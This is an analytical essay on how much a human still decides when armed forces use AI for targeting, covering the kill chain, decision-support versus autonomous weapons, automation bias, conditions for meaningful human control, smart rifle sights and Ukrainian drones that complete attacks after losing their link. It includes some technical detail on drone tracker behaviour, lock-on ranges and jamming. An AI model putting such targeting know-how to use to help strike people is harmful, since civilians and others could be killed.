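# Human agency and machine decision-making when soldiers fight with AI

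## What do people and machines each do in a military strike?

Military targeting means choosing people or objects to attack, attacking them and checking the result. Armed forces now use artificial intelligence (AI) to find vehicles in drone video, rank possible targets, follow them as they move and propose a weapon. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) cites Delta in Ukraine, Gospel and Lavender in Israel, and the American Maven Smart System as examples of such systems. Formally, a person still decides whether to use force. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands US forces in the Middle East, wrote in March 2026 that humans will always make the final decision on what to shoot and when, and that AI tools can shorten processes from hours or days to seconds.

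Those two statements are in tension. Human agency is a person's capacity to make a choice and act on it, so that the outcome depends on that person's own judgment. If software does days of preparation in seconds, the person may have a great deal left to judge or almost nothing, depending on what the person and the software each do at each point of an attack.

### One lorry, six steps

Armed forces divide an attack into steps, together called the targeting cycle, or "kill chain". The American version grew out of a prediction by General Ronald Fogleman, then head of the US Air Force. He said in October 1996 that early in the 21st century armed forces would be able to find any moving object on Earth, fix its position or track it, and target it. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Find, Fix, Track, Target, Engage, Assess* (2000), the remark became an unofficial slogan, and "engage" and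 "assess" were added later. American texts call the fourth step "target", but "select" is clearer because "target" also means the thing under attack.

Planners prepare most air strikes about three or four days ahead. The six steps matter most for strikes on unplanned targets, which may leave only minutes to act. Suppose that rockets fired from a nearby farming district have been falling on an army camp. At dusk, a lorry backs out of a barn in the district carrying long metal tubes, which may be launch rails or irrigation pipe.

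A person or a machine first has to find the lorry. Before AI, an analyst had to notice it on drone video or a patrol had to report it by radio. Software can now scan satellite images for change and flag anything unusual. Airwars' *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain* describes an invented strike using technology that Airwars says advanced militaries already use. In it, the software flags twelve sites in a month, including a disused community centre with unmarked trucks outside. Airwars warns that these algorithms may struggle to tell a threat from ordinary variation in the surroundings. A working farm, for example, changes every day. The headquarters still sets the criteria for what deserves a closer look, under its commander's guidance.

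Fixing the lorry means establishing what it is and exactly where it is. According to *JP 3-60* (2018), the last public edition of US joint targeting doctrine, this step should produce a positive identification, a location accurate enough to attack, and an estimate of how long the target will stay exposed. Analysts used to do this by comparing the video with intercepted calls and older reports. Now object-recognition software can label the lorry a launcher, while other programs connect a phone in the cab to its owner and the owner to known fighters. False positives, which are people or objects that the system wrongly marks as targets, are most likely to occur at this step. A human formally confirms the identification, and the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* calls that decision crucial to having a valid target.

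To track the lorry, a person used to keep a camera on it and hand the task over to the next aircraft when fuel ran low. Computer vision does much of this tedious work well. If the track breaks, the crew may have to fix the lorry's position again, or even find it again, and a different lorry may come out from under the trees. People decide which sensors to take off other jobs to keep watching, but they make few other choices in this step, so machines can take it over with less formal change than any other.

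Doctrine places the decision in the selection step. Staff officers check the lorry against the rules of engagement (the orders that say when troops may use force), the law of war and the list of places that nobody may strike. They estimate the harm to civilians nearby, choose a weapon and ask for approval. According to the Air Force doctrine, this can be the longest step because it has so many requirements. Software can suggest which unit should fire, and one American company has advertised a chatbot that helps to choose the munition. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025) reports that some commentators think AI could help to estimate civilian harm, for instance by mapping critical infrastructure. A human still gives the approval, but it may be any of several people. An air commander can delegate the authority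 to the chief of the operations floor, or to an aircrew with conditions attached. For some sensitive targets, the authority belongs to someone above the commander of the whole joint force.

After someone approves the strike, the engage step begins. A controller passes the order to a crew, who must receive and understand it before they fire. Software can write the order in the right format and send it, and a guided weapon can steer itself onto the lorry. *JP 3-60* requires identification to continue throughout the engagement in case something changes that affects the decision, so a crew member who sees a farmer unloading pipe has a last chance to stop.

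The last step is assessment. Analysts used to study the footage to see whether the weapon had hit and what damage it had done. Programs can now help estimate the damage from imagery. People decide whether to strike again, and if they look closely enough, they also learn at this stage what the tubes were.

The steps are less separate in practice than on paper. If an armed drone spots the lorry itself, finding and fixing happen almost at once, and selection and engagement may follow without a lengthy approval process. People were already carrying out hurried strikes before modern AI. *It's About Time* (Benitez, 2017) describes one in Baghdad on April 7, 2003. Saddam Hussein was reported sighted at about 2 p.m., a bomber was re-routed at 2:48, and by 3 there was a large crater. The strike did not kill Saddam, and American troops captured him that December. The U.S. Air Force warns that a compressed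 decision leaves too little time for detailed coordination, and that crews may attack with a munition that is not the best one for the job.

### Why armed forces want the software

Drones, satellites and intercepted phones produce more material than people can examine, and a lorry filmed yesterday may have moved by the time an analyst finds it in the video. Armies want software that can sift the material while it is still useful, and with fewer staff. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco report that in 2022 a 20-person team in the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps did targeting work that had taken 2,000 people in the Iraq war of 2003. That comparison covers staff numbers, not the quality of the targets or the time each person spent on one. Volume, speed and staffing are reasons to use software that helps a person decide, but jamming is a reason to do without the person at the moment of attack. A drone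 that has lost its radio link cannot show its operator a picture or wait for an answer, so an army that wants it to keep working must let it carry on alone. In Ukraine's attack on Russian airfields in June 2025, operators chose the final targets on their screens, but the drones could adjust their flight after losing the signal.

### What still needs a human act?

Discussions of military AI tend to group together kinds of system that differ in what a person must still do before force is used.

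A decision support system gives information, rankings or recommendations, which a person must then act on. It may describe (there is a lorry at the barn), predict (the lorry will reach the ridge in ten minutes) or recommend (use this drone and this missile). If it mistakes pipe for launch rails, a strike follows only if somebody believes it and gives an order. People can use such software at almost any point of the cycle, including long before a weapon is in the air.

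The last thing a person must do with an autonomous weapon system is switch it on. The weapon then selects and engages targets without further intervention, using a target profile that people wrote earlier. A false positive leads directly to an attack unless something interrupts it. Such weapons predate modern AI and do not require it. Some classifications include landmines, and Israel's Harpy drone could detect and attack radar transmitters in the early 1990s. The newer Russian V2U drone searches an area and then destroys itself on its target. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* cites reports that the V2U can perceive and strike a target with no operator involved.

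A large class of weapons falls between these, which the Pentagon calls semi-autonomous. The operator selects a target, or a specific group of targets, and the weapon does the rest. The human's part is the selection, which can be out of date when the weapon arrives. In a hypothetical case published by Just Security, a brigade sends a swarm of drones against a particular formation of tanks that aerial reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to seek cover. The American definition does not settle whether the original selection covers a lone tank in the next field.

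A human-machine team is people and AI systems sharing the tasks of one mission. The term describes how they divide the work, but by itself it does not answer the question about the human act. One operator might command two drones that only film, one that fires after approval and one that attacks on its own once launched, so the question has to be asked about each drone. It also has to be asked about each of the AI "teammates" that the company Scale AI advertises for command posts, which are agents that would plan, test and carry out actions in several steps. An agent that only drafts a plan is decision support. If it can also send the order to a weapon, its classification depends on whose consent the order needs.

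What people and machines each do can change while the hardware stays the same. The American Patriot air defence system has a manual mode, in which the operator engages the target, and an "auto-fire" mode, in which the system does. Blanchard and Bruun conclude that a system's type depends more on its configuration, rules of engagement and place in the command structure than on what it is built from. They also argue that a decision support system becomes a de facto autonomous weapon when its operator passively approves whatever the software recommends. This argument concerns how much the operator's approval matters, which the test above cannot detect because the operator still presses the button.

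### In the loop, on the loop

In the usual terms, a person is "in the loop" if each attack needs their approval, and "on the loop" if the machine proceeds unless they stop it. The official American definition of an autonomous weapon, which DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) reproduces, includes on-the-loop weapons, which an operator supervises and can override.

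An army can move a person between being in the loop and on the loop, in either direction, by changing a procedure. The American company Anduril markets its Altius drone as having an operator on the loop, and the drone can reportedly carry out a whole mission by itself. Yet according to a 2023 interview with Anduril's chief executive, the operator makes the final call on every engagement, which puts that operator in the loop. Horowitz (2025) points out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that US policy does not require a human in the loop, although officials and experts often say it does. In June 2026 a Pentagon official nonetheless said that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions, according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a syndicated Bloomberg story about targeting doctrine that the Pentagon had revised that April without publishing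 it. The new doctrine foresees a shift to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". This is consistent with the official's statement if the official was describing present practice and the doctrine a future one. A presidential memo that June also ordered an update of the directive on autonomous weapons, according to AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026).

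Even if everyone agreed on each person's place in the process, it would still be unclear how much each person decides. The analyst in the Airwars story is in the loop. Software has given a man named Christo a score of seven out of ten for likely membership of the enemy force, which meets the threshold. The analyst has three minutes to review social media posts in a language the analyst can't read, a map of contacts and a record of movements. As time runs short, the analyst skips the remaining evidence and confirms the score. The story is fiction and isn't evidence of how often this happens, but it shows that this could happen without anyone breaking the rule that a human must approve.

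Suppose an officer on the loop switches on an autonomous weapon for ten minutes against one type of attack boat, in a stretch of sea she knows is empty of civilian ships. She approves no individual attack, but she has fixed the place, the time and the kind of target, and she can foresee fairly well what the weapon will hit. She has arguably decided more than the analyst did. "In" and "on" the loop describe a person's position relative to the trigger, but not what that person knew, how long there was to think, or whether refusing was a real option.

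### Trusting the machine too much or too little

Much then depends on how people treat the machine's output. Automation bias is relying on automated output more than its reliability warrants, and it leads to two kinds of error. An error of commission is following wrong output, as when a driver follows the satnav onto a flooded road despite a sign that says the road is closed. An error of omission is missing a problem because the machine didn't flag it, as when a writer sends off a letter with "form" where "from" should be because the spelling checker underlined nothing. In the case of the lorry, accepting the label "launcher" is an error of commission, and failing to notice the family car behind the lorry, which no software had marked, is an error of omission.

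Blanchard and Bruun quote a definition of automation bias as placing more trust in automated output than in one's own critical thinking. This definition is too broad, because trusting a machine over oneself is sensible in situations where the machine is more reliable. Trust becomes bias only when it exceeds the machine's reliability.

The opposite failure is algorithm aversion, which means rejecting automated advice even when it is more reliable than the alternative. An example is a driver whose navigation app once led them into a traffic jam, and who has relied on hunches ever since and arrived later as a result. Algorithm aversion can also be dangerous in a strike, because a crew that has learned to ignore its software may ignore a correct warning that the building beside the barn is a school.

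Calibrated trust is reliance that matches how reliable the system is in the situation at hand. A driver with calibrated trust follows the satnav on the motorway but watches the road signs on a new housing estate that the map may not show yet. An officer with calibrated trust would rely on the lorry detector in open desert at noon, where it had tested well, but check by eye at dusk among barns. This is difficult because the officer has to know where the detector is weak. AI systems are prone to fail in surroundings their makers didn't design them for, and Blanchard and Bruun note that the systems' faults can be hard to predict or barely perceptible, sometimes until the harm is done.

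## When does a person count as having made the decision?

An officer can have calibrated trust in a machine, relying on it as much as its accuracy warrants, without making the decision. With a very accurate detector, the officer could do this by approving everything it flagged, but the officer's own judgment would then have no effect on the outcome. An officer can also make a decision with poorly calibrated trust, as when overruling good advice on a hunch.

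Suppose software labels the lorry at the barn a rocket launcher, with 85 per cent confidence, and recommends a strike by a drone already overhead. An officer with the authority to approve the strike looks at the screen for thirty seconds and approves it, and the drone fires. The log records a human decision, but accounts of human agency differ on whether she made one.

### Agency shared between people and machines

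Ingvild Bode, a professor of international relations, argues in *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* (2025) that the choice belongs wholly to neither the officer nor the software. She calls this distributed agency. She draws on actor-network theory, a school of social research that counts whatever takes part in a process as an actor in it, and she places agency in the relations between people and technologies. Their interactions range from those that leave more room for human agency to those that leave more for machine agency. People shape even the machine's share, since engineers chose what the detector should look for and other people labelled the pictures used to train it.

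The thirty-second approval lies towards the machine end. Software found the lorry, identified it and matched it with a weapon, and the officer consented. If she had opened the unprocessed video and asked for another pass over the barn, her approval would lie nearer the human end.

Bode also explains how a sensible division of labour can go wrong. Military planners like to give people and machines the tasks each does best, and a 2018 British defence ministry paper makes this its guiding principle. Critics reply that automating some tasks changes the ones left to people. The officer who used to look for launchers now watches a detector that is usually right, and people find it hard to stay vigilant at that kind of work. Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024), in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, similarly distrust the word "support" because it presupposes that the software strengthens the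 person who uses it.

The spectrum describes a shift well, but it doesn't show where the officer stops being the one who decided. Bode offers it as a first reflection and proposes that armed forces map their own practices along it. She suggests that a shift towards the machine may matter less in data processing than in nominating targets.

Peter Layton goes further in *Human-Machine Teaming's Shared Cognition Changes How War is Made* (2025), a commentary for the British defence think tank RUSI. He argues that the people and software in a human-machine team think jointly, which he calls shared cognition, and that such teams are "truly new actors" in war. Designers can give more of the thinking to either the people or the software. He would presumably say that the team decided to strike the lorry, with the software doing most of the thinking.

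Treating the team as the actor can reveal patterns that no single approval shows. Software handles best what it can count, so a team that relies on it may drift towards targets that are easy to find and count. A hundred officers might each approve a defensible strike on a lorry without anyone having decided to make lorries the main target. Layton suspects that something similar happened in Gaza, where Israeli personnel reportedly often approved recommendations after only twenty seconds. He also suggests that decision software may have helped push the war in Ukraine towards fixed positions in 2023, though he calls this unprovable. Orders, ammunition and political aims could also explain both patterns, so the two wars illustrate his idea more than they support it. The idea also leaves the officer's own part unexamined, because the team counts as having decided whether or not she studied the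 video.

### The officer as the only one who decides

Many soldiers would say that the officer plainly makes the decision, just as a gunner with a rangefinder decides where to shoot. They would point out that software wants nothing and doesn't understand what a lorry is for or what it means to burn one, and that commanders have always acted on reports they could not fully check. *"New" Challenges for Future C2* (2025), a paper on army command, argues that standard procedures already give commanders acceptable but not absolute control. In an invented scenario in *Meaningful Human Command* (2026), a commander lets an uncrewed vehicle carry out part of a rescue within set limits but keeps ultimate authority over the mission. *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* traces popular ideas of military AI to Cold War films, in which robots become "autonomous characters", and argues that these ideas distract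 from the human work that automation depends on.

Much of the instrument view is right. The lorry case doesn't require the software to have intentions, and its influence on the strike goes back to the people who built, bought and configured it. The instrument view also helps us avoid reading too much into the thirty seconds, which were plenty if the officer had already been watching the lorry for an hour when the recommendation arrived.

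The comparison with a rangefinder fails, however, because a rangefinder measures the distance to a target the gunner has already chosen. The software flagged the lorry, proposed what to do about it and left out whatever it had ranked lower. Stanford FSI's *Who Holds the Reins?* argues that a system that controls the number and variety of options can steer people towards choices they might not have made on their own, often without their noticing.

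A staff report is a closer match, since a staff also selects. But the officer can ask a captain how he knows something, she may remember that he exaggerated last week, and he can tell her that he isn't sure. Bode lists the inability to say "I don't know" among the typical traits of machine agency. Some AI systems can explain their advice on request, but Hill and Blair (2025) warn in *Alien Oracles* that the explanation may sound plausible and bear little resemblance to the computation behind the advice. A staff report may also contain machine output, so an officer who never opens the software may still read a briefing by someone who did. Anna Nadibaidze points out in Project Ploughshares' *Q&A* that decision support systems are officially tools but can inform decisions both directly and indirectly.

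The instrument view is weakest where it counts the approval as the officer's decision regardless of what she knew or could have done. That would be a mistake even without computers, because a general who signs a typed list without reading it has not judged the names on it. A person's agency can therefore shrink without anything else gaining agency. In the officer's case, what she must contribute to the decision matters more than whether software has agency.

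### Prediction and judgment

One answer comes from economics. *Artificial Intelligence in War* (Goldfarb and Lindsay, 2020) divides a decision into data, prediction, judgment and action. Prediction is filling in missing information from the information at hand. Judgment is determining what is valuable, and so how good or bad each possible result would be. In the lorry case, the drone video is the data, "85 per cent likely to be a launcher" is the prediction, and the missile is the action. The judgment is how much it matters to stop a launcher and how bad it would be to kill a farmer.

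A simplified calculation shows that the same prediction can support opposite decisions. Let p be the probability that the lorry is a launcher, B the benefit of destroying a launcher, and H the harm of destroying a farm lorry. If the only options are to strike or not, striking does more good than harm on average when p × B is greater than (1 − p) × H, which means that p must be greater than H ÷ (H + B). An officer for whom the mistake is four times as bad as the success is good needs p above 0.8, and at 0.85 she strikes. An officer for whom it is nine times as bad needs p above 0.9 and holds back. (The law of war does not reduce to one ratio, and a real officer might wait for a better look.)

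Goldfarb and Lindsay argue that judgment becomes more valuable as machines make prediction easier. Somebody has to decide whether each new prediction is worth acting on, and sometimes a person can do that in advance. If headquarters has ordered crews to strike anything in a district that the machine scores above 80 per cent, that one judgment covers every lorry, and an officer who checks that 85 is more than 80 is only carrying it out. If she also considers that it is planting season and that the farm has just bought irrigation pipe, she is making a judgment herself. Whether she made the decision therefore depends largely on who judged what was worth striking, and when.

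The same essay warns against automation where the goal is clear but the data are poor, and gives targeting error as the example. "Destroy launchers" is a clear goal, but software can apply it to dim footage as easily as to good footage.

Goldfarb and Lindsay (2022) conclude in *Prediction and Judgment* that relying more on AI will make people more important in war. Their claim is about what armies will need, which armies may not provide. If recommendations rise from ten a day to a hundred and the same officer handles them all in the same hours, she has to make ten times as many judgments with a tenth of the time for each. The predictions themselves also depend partly on human judgment, because somebody had to decide which vehicles in the training pictures counted as launchers.

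### Tracking and tracing

Philosophers have approached the problem through the idea of control. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) sets out two necessary conditions for "meaningful human control", a phrase diplomats were already using without a detailed theory. The paper adapts a theory of moral responsibility in which people control an action if the process that produced it responds to reasons and is their own.

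The tracking condition requires the whole system of people, interfaces and software to respond to the relevant human moral reasons and facts. We can test this by asking what would have happened if the circumstances had been different. Would the label have changed if the lorry had been carrying pipe? If children had been in the yard, would they have appeared on the officer's screen, and would the strike have stopped?

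A system can get the right result for the wrong reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that told wolves from huskies without error, but only by responding to the snow in the background of most of the wolf pictures. If the lorry detector had learned to associate launchers with dusk and dirt tracks, its label might be right by luck, and even a strike on a real launcher would then fail the tracking condition. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) adds that a system can track near-term reasons perfectly but fail to track more distant ones. The strike might stop tonight's rockets, as the officer wants, but draw the local farmers into the war, which her commander wants to avoid.

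Tracing requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system be able to understand what it can do and that others may rightly hold that person to account for its effects. That person may have done the relevant thinking long before those effects occur. A drunk driver, for example, is unfit to choose when he crashes, but was fit to choose when he started drinking. Someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin has to accept the result, and so does an officer who knowingly resolves to approve every score above 80.

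Tracing fails if the people who understand the system are not the people who accept responsibility for it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine programmers who know the system's limits but assume that commanders will take care of its use. The commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the system.

Together the conditions rule out approvals that would pass under the instrument view, such as a button pressed by reflex when a light comes on. But they apply to a system, and the person who satisfies tracing need not be the officer. The system may track the reasons of a designer or a legislator. The strike on the lorry could therefore be under meaningful human control even if the officer had contributed nothing to it.

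### Five conditions of agency

To tell whether a person made a decision, we need conditions that apply to one person at one moment. The AutoPractices Project's *Strengthening Human Agency in the Military Domain* (2026), which Nadibaidze and Bode prepared with input from 49 participants in various fields, comes close to providing them. It defines human agency as the capacity to understand and reasonably foresee a system's functions and effects, to deliberate and decide in time, and to act in a way that can affect the system's use. In notes for a June UN meeting, Bode (2026) described control as "nominal" when people appear to perform important functions but lack the time, information or cognitive capacity for them. Together with the accounts of judgment and control, these definitions yield five conditions: information, time, understanding, the power to refuse, and an effect on the outcome.

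To count as having made the decision, a person needs information that is relevant to the choice and includes something the software did not select. Stanford FSI argues that oversight may be illusory if people rely on the same inputs as the machine. An officer who sees only a cropped picture of a barn and a score can check little more than whether the score is high. A patrol's report or footage of the barn from that morning would give her something to compare with what the software shows her.

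The time an officer needs depends on how much they still have to weigh. Thirty seconds may be enough for an officer who has watched the lorry for an hour, but it is too short for one who has just come on shift and must also think about the house behind the barn.

Understanding means knowing what the strike would do and knowing the system well enough to judge how far to trust it. This takes more than information, because an officer may have all the video and still not know that the detector fails at dusk. Hill and Blair challenge this condition. They expect AI to propose strategies that work but that no commander can follow, much as AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, once played a winning move that masters first took for a mistake. They propose having several independently developed AI systems analyse the same problem, as in artillery, where a mission proceeds only when independently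 calculated firing solutions agree. Agreement among the systems would justify trust, and a human would be brought in if they disagreed.

The essay reports no trial of this scheme, which depends heavily on the detectors making independent errors. If two detectors each mislabel one farm lorry in ten and their errors are unrelated, both will mislabel the same lorry only about once in a hundred. If both learned from the same desert footage, they may mislabel the same lorries, and their agreement is then very weak evidence. The officer does not have to follow the computation, just as she does not have to know how her radio works, but she does have to understand when agreement is good evidence.

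A person has the power to refuse if saying no, or asking for more time, is a real option. The theory that Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven build on excuses people who act under coercive threats, but lesser pressures can also take away a real choice. An officer cannot refuse if her screen offers two missiles and no way to decline. Adding a "reject" button gives her little more power to refuse if officers who reject recommendations soon lose their posts.

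The last condition is that the person's judgment affects the outcome. *Human-controllable AI* (2025), a review of work on human control, requires that human choices "truly shape the ultimate outcome". A counterfactual test can check this by asking whether the result would have been different if the officer's judgment had changed but the lorry, the software and everyone else had stayed the same. Suppose she had concluded that the tubes were irrigation pipe. If the drone would have turned away, her judgment had an effect. If the software would have sent the same recommendation to a colleague who approves nearly everything, the lorry would have burned anyway, so her power to refuse did not let her decide what happened to it.

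The test has to specify the result, because a refusal that delays the strike by ten minutes may give the farmer time to unload, or may only change when he dies. Passing the test is also not enough to count as having made the decision. An officer who would approve anything on the screen still passes, because the strike would have stopped if she had judged otherwise, even though no evidence could have led her to do so.

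Failing the test also does not excuse a person. If two officers can each authorise the strike and both want it, neither could have saved the lorry by refusing, but it would be odd to conclude that nobody decided. The test gives a sensible answer when applied to the pair, because the lorry would have survived if both had judged otherwise. It measures how far an outcome depended on someone's judgment, not whether that person is to blame. The theory of responsibility behind tracking and tracing bases responsibility on how a person actually came to act and does not require that she could have changed the outcome.

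A person can easily meet some of the five conditions and fail others. The officer who has just come on shift can stop the strike with one word, so she has the power to refuse and her judgment has an effect. But she has seen only a score and has had no time to look further, so she doesn't know whether the lorry should be hit.

An analyst down the corridor may have the opposite problem. He has studied the video all afternoon, knows the detector is weak at dusk and is sure the tubes are pipe. He refuses to endorse the strike, but his superior approves it without reading his objection. Meeting one condition well does not make up for failing another, so more time would not help the analyst, just as a stronger veto would not help the officer who has just come on shift.

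The officer who has watched for an hour, knows the detector's weakness, has the patrol's report and can call off the drone meets all five conditions. Her thirty-second approval is her own decision, even though software recommended it. It is still her decision if the tubes turn out to be pipe, although a bad one.

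## What does a soldier decide when the sight or the drone tracks the target?

Unlike the officer at her screen, who approved an attack for others to carry out, a rifleman or a drone pilot decides and acts within seconds, using a weapon that contains the software. Whether they meet the condition that judgment must affect the outcome depends on timing. Each attack has a last human act that can still change what the weapon hits, such as holding a trigger or locking on to a target. That act tends to come earlier as the machine takes over more of the attack.

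### The computerised rifle sight

A computerised sight takes over very few of the soldier's decisions. The company Smart Shooter sells one called SMASH, which fits on an ordinary assault rifle. According to the defence publisher Janes, the sight finds a possible target and draws a box around it. The soldier selects the target and locks on with a switch near the front of the rifle. The soldier then holds the trigger, and the computer delays the shot until the rifle is lined up to hit.

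This helps because small drones are hard to hit. Suppose one crosses 100 metres away at 15 metres a second. A bullet averaging 850 metres a second takes about 0.12 seconds to reach it, and the drone moves about 1.8 metres in that time. Without help, the soldier would have to aim nearly two metres ahead of a target the size of a dinner plate.

The soldier still decides what to shoot at and whether to shoot. Until the sight lines up, the soldier can still stop the shot, because releasing the trigger or swinging the rifle away should keep it from firing. This is close to what a soldier decides with an ordinary rifle, except that the shot comes slightly after the decision. As Janes describes it, the sight checks whether the rifle will hit the target, so the soldier still has to notice a comrade stepping into the line of fire.

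The soldier may still need help choosing the target. In *Army orders rifle-mounted smart scopes to down small drones* (Schogol, 2026), Scott Thompson of Smart Shooter says the user identifies the target either independently or with guidance from a detection system. Army Recognition's *U.S. Orders More SMASH 2000LE Fire Control Systems* (2026) reports that the 2000LE version can also connect to outside sensors and command networks. If the network warns of an enemy drone on the left and a drone appears there, a soldier with three seconds to react will probably shoot it. Tracking a moving shape doesn't show whose drone it is. The sight also works against ground targets, where a mistake can kill a person.

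American forces are now buying hundreds of these sights. A Pentagon task force ordered just over 200 in March 2026 for $6.1 million, or about $30,000 each. In May, Smart Shooter announced a $10.7 million Army order for delivery between July and September. Army Recognition reports that the sight improves the chance of a hit but gives no figure, and no independent hit rate seems to be public.

### Displays that mark threats

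A display in a helmet or goggles can put a mark over people or objects that software has classed as threats. Even if the soldier decides every shot, these marks can influence who gets shot more than SMASH does. The US Army has spent years developing a headset that could show them, first with Microsoft and since 2025 with Anduril.

Suppose a patrol with such displays walks up to the barn. A red frame appears around a man at the gate who is holding something long, but not around a figure at an upstairs window. If the long object is a rake, the soldier can see that and hold fire, so the soldier still makes the final decision about whether to shoot. But the frame has led the soldier to look at the man before the window, and the soldier has had to reject the label before recognizing him as a farmer. Even a correct frame takes attention that the soldier could have given to something else.

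Drone crews already use screens that mark targets for them. Martyshchenko's Radio Svoboda report *«Знайшов – уразив»* ("Found it, hit it") quotes someone praising the software because it can put a square around a target a kilometre away that you might not see yourself. One Ukrainian module, ZIR, can label infantry, civilian cars, minivans and tanks and lock on from a kilometre away, according to *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study by the think tank CSIS that draws on dozens of interviews with officials and manufacturers. An operator who can't make out the target without the square can't check the label either, and so lacks the independent information needed to make a decision.

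AI-assisted drones also regularly failed in battlefield tests to detect targets that sharp-eyed pilots could spot, an officer in Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces told Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*. A pilot who looked only inside the software's squares would have missed them too. Neither report measures how much the squares changed what crews attacked.

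### Drones that finish the attack alone

The last human act in a Ukrainian drone attack can come well before the explosion. The New York Times' *The Dawn of the A.I. Drone* (2025) describes an attack on warehouses near the village of Borysivka, where a surveillance drone had seen signs of a Russian drone team. Jamming had already stopped two attempts with ordinary drones. A pilot called Lipa then flew a Bumblebee, a drone supplied by a venture of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. His navigator, Bober, compared the picture with a digital map and agreed that they had the right building. Lipa flipped a switch, and the drone dived. The radio link failed on the way down, but the drone still hit the wall, though nobody could tell whether it had harmed any soldiers.

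Lipa and Bober's choice met most of the five conditions for a decision. They had a map as well as the picture, each could object, and the attack depended on their agreement. But once the link was lost, they could not have saved anyone who walked up to the building, whatever they learned.

CSIS describes a module, priced at about $50 to $100, from the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law. The pilot finds a moving lorry in a zoomed part of the picture and flips a switch. A red square appears around the lorry, and the software takes over the flying. One algorithm follows the lorry, a second flies the drone, and a neural network keeps redrawing the lorry's outline.

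A basic tracker stores the patch of the image that the pilot marked, searches the next frame for the most similar patch, and steers the drone towards it. Because the lorry grows and turns in the picture as the drone approaches, the tracker has to keep replacing the stored patch with a newer one. The software doesn't need to identify the patch as a lorry to do any of this.

A lock can slip to another object when something hides part of the target. Suppose the software scores each possible match from 0 to 1. In the open, the lorry scores 0.9 and a parked van scores 0.6, so the drone follows the lorry. When the lorry passes behind a tree, the part still visible scores only 0.4, and the van becomes the best match. The drone then turns towards the van, unless the designers have set the software to reject any match below, say, 0.7. A lock can also drift if each new patch takes in a little more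 of the hedge behind the lorry, until the stored patch is mostly hedge.

Detection gets harder with distance. A developer in Ukraine's National Guard told Euromaidan Press that it quickly becomes unreliable when the target covers only a few pixels. With a camera 1,280 pixels wide and a 60-degree view, an eight-metre lorry seen side-on covers about 22 pixels at 400 metres but only four or five at 2,000. A zoom lens helps, but good optics are expensive for a drone that the crew will use only once.

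Newer trackers are also trained to recognise kinds of object. DroneXL's *Ukraine's AI Drone Revolution Hits Hardware Reality* (2025) credits The Fourth Law's module with following targets through shadow and tree cover, where simpler trackers lose them. A pilot called Mex told Pavlov and Hunder, reporting for Reuters, that his system has a memory of motorcycles, cars and so on, and that if he sets his aiming point two or three kilometres away, the software moves it onto the car. This helps if he meant to hit the car, but if he meant the dugout beside it, the software has changed his choice of target and he may have little time to notice.

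The pilot can call the attack off only while the radio link works. The company NORDA Dynamics tested its Underdog module on an unarmed drone that chased a car across farmland. The test pilot locked on, took his hands off the controls, and twice took control back just before impact. Another widely used system, VGI-9, lets the pilot nudge the drone during its final dive if the link holds. Without a link, the pilot can neither nudge the drone nor stop it, so locking on is the pilot's last decision that affects the attack.

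However, a machine doesn't always complete the attack when the link is lost. VGI-9 has a cruise control that holds height, speed and direction through a jammed area so that the pilot can take over again on the far side. The War Zone said that in early Ukrainian videos, an autopilot may simply have kept the drone on course after the link failed. A drone that only holds its course will miss a lorry that turns off the road, and may hit whatever is where the lorry would have been.

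How long the pilot may be unable to intervene depends on how far from the target the drone locks on. NORDA's first modules could lock on from 400 metres, and by summer 2025 the range had reached 2,000. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers 400 metres in about 14 seconds and 2,000 metres in 72. Small Russian jammers protect a radius of about 200 to 300 metres, so against one of those the pilot might lose the signal for only the last 11 seconds. Long-range jamming or a hill in the way could block it for all 72 seconds. Pilots therefore must choose between locking on early, while they still have a signal, and waiting for a better look at a target they might then be unable to hit.

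A soldier may have to decide quickly. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s terminal guidance FPV drone bypasses Russian jamming in new footage* describes an intercepted video in which the drone lost its signal several times. At 56 seconds the screen showed that the drone was awaiting confirmation of the target, and by 62 seconds it had locked on. Six seconds may be enough time for a pilot who has already been watching the target, just as thirty seconds were enough for the officer who had watched the lorry for an hour.

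Some drones no longer need a person to mark the target. An expert quoted in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* says an operator guides the drone to the right area, and the drone then searches for the target and identifies it on its own. The company X-Drone has trained software to find and hit stationary targets such as oil tanks. With such drones, a person chooses only the area and the kind of target, which makes them autonomous weapons in the sense used earlier. The New York Times found no publicly known drone in this war that automated every step of a mission, though reports about Russia's V2U cast some doubt on this. A Ukrainian developer told Euromaidan Press that both sides already have the capability but don't use it widely. Ukraine's official position is that a human must make any decision to strike.

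### How often do they hit?

The reported gains are large, but most of the figures come from people with a commercial interest. CSIS reports that autonomous navigation raises the success rate from about 10–20 per cent to about 70–80 per cent. DroneXL cites preliminary data from one brigade whose hit rate rose from 20 to 80 per cent with The Fourth Law's module. DroneXL (2026) gives a rate of over 70 per cent for Schmidt's drones.

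If each drone has the same chance p of hitting, an attack needs 1/p drones on average for one hit. That is about eight drones at 12 per cent and 1.3 at 75 per cent. These figures fit the CSIS study's claim that crews now need one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. But the saving depends heavily on the pilot's hit rate without the module. Frontline operators told CSIS that most cheap drone missions succeed 10 to 15 per cent of the time, while highly skilled pilots manage 30 to 50 per cent. Compared with a pilot who hits half the time, the module saves less than one drone per target.

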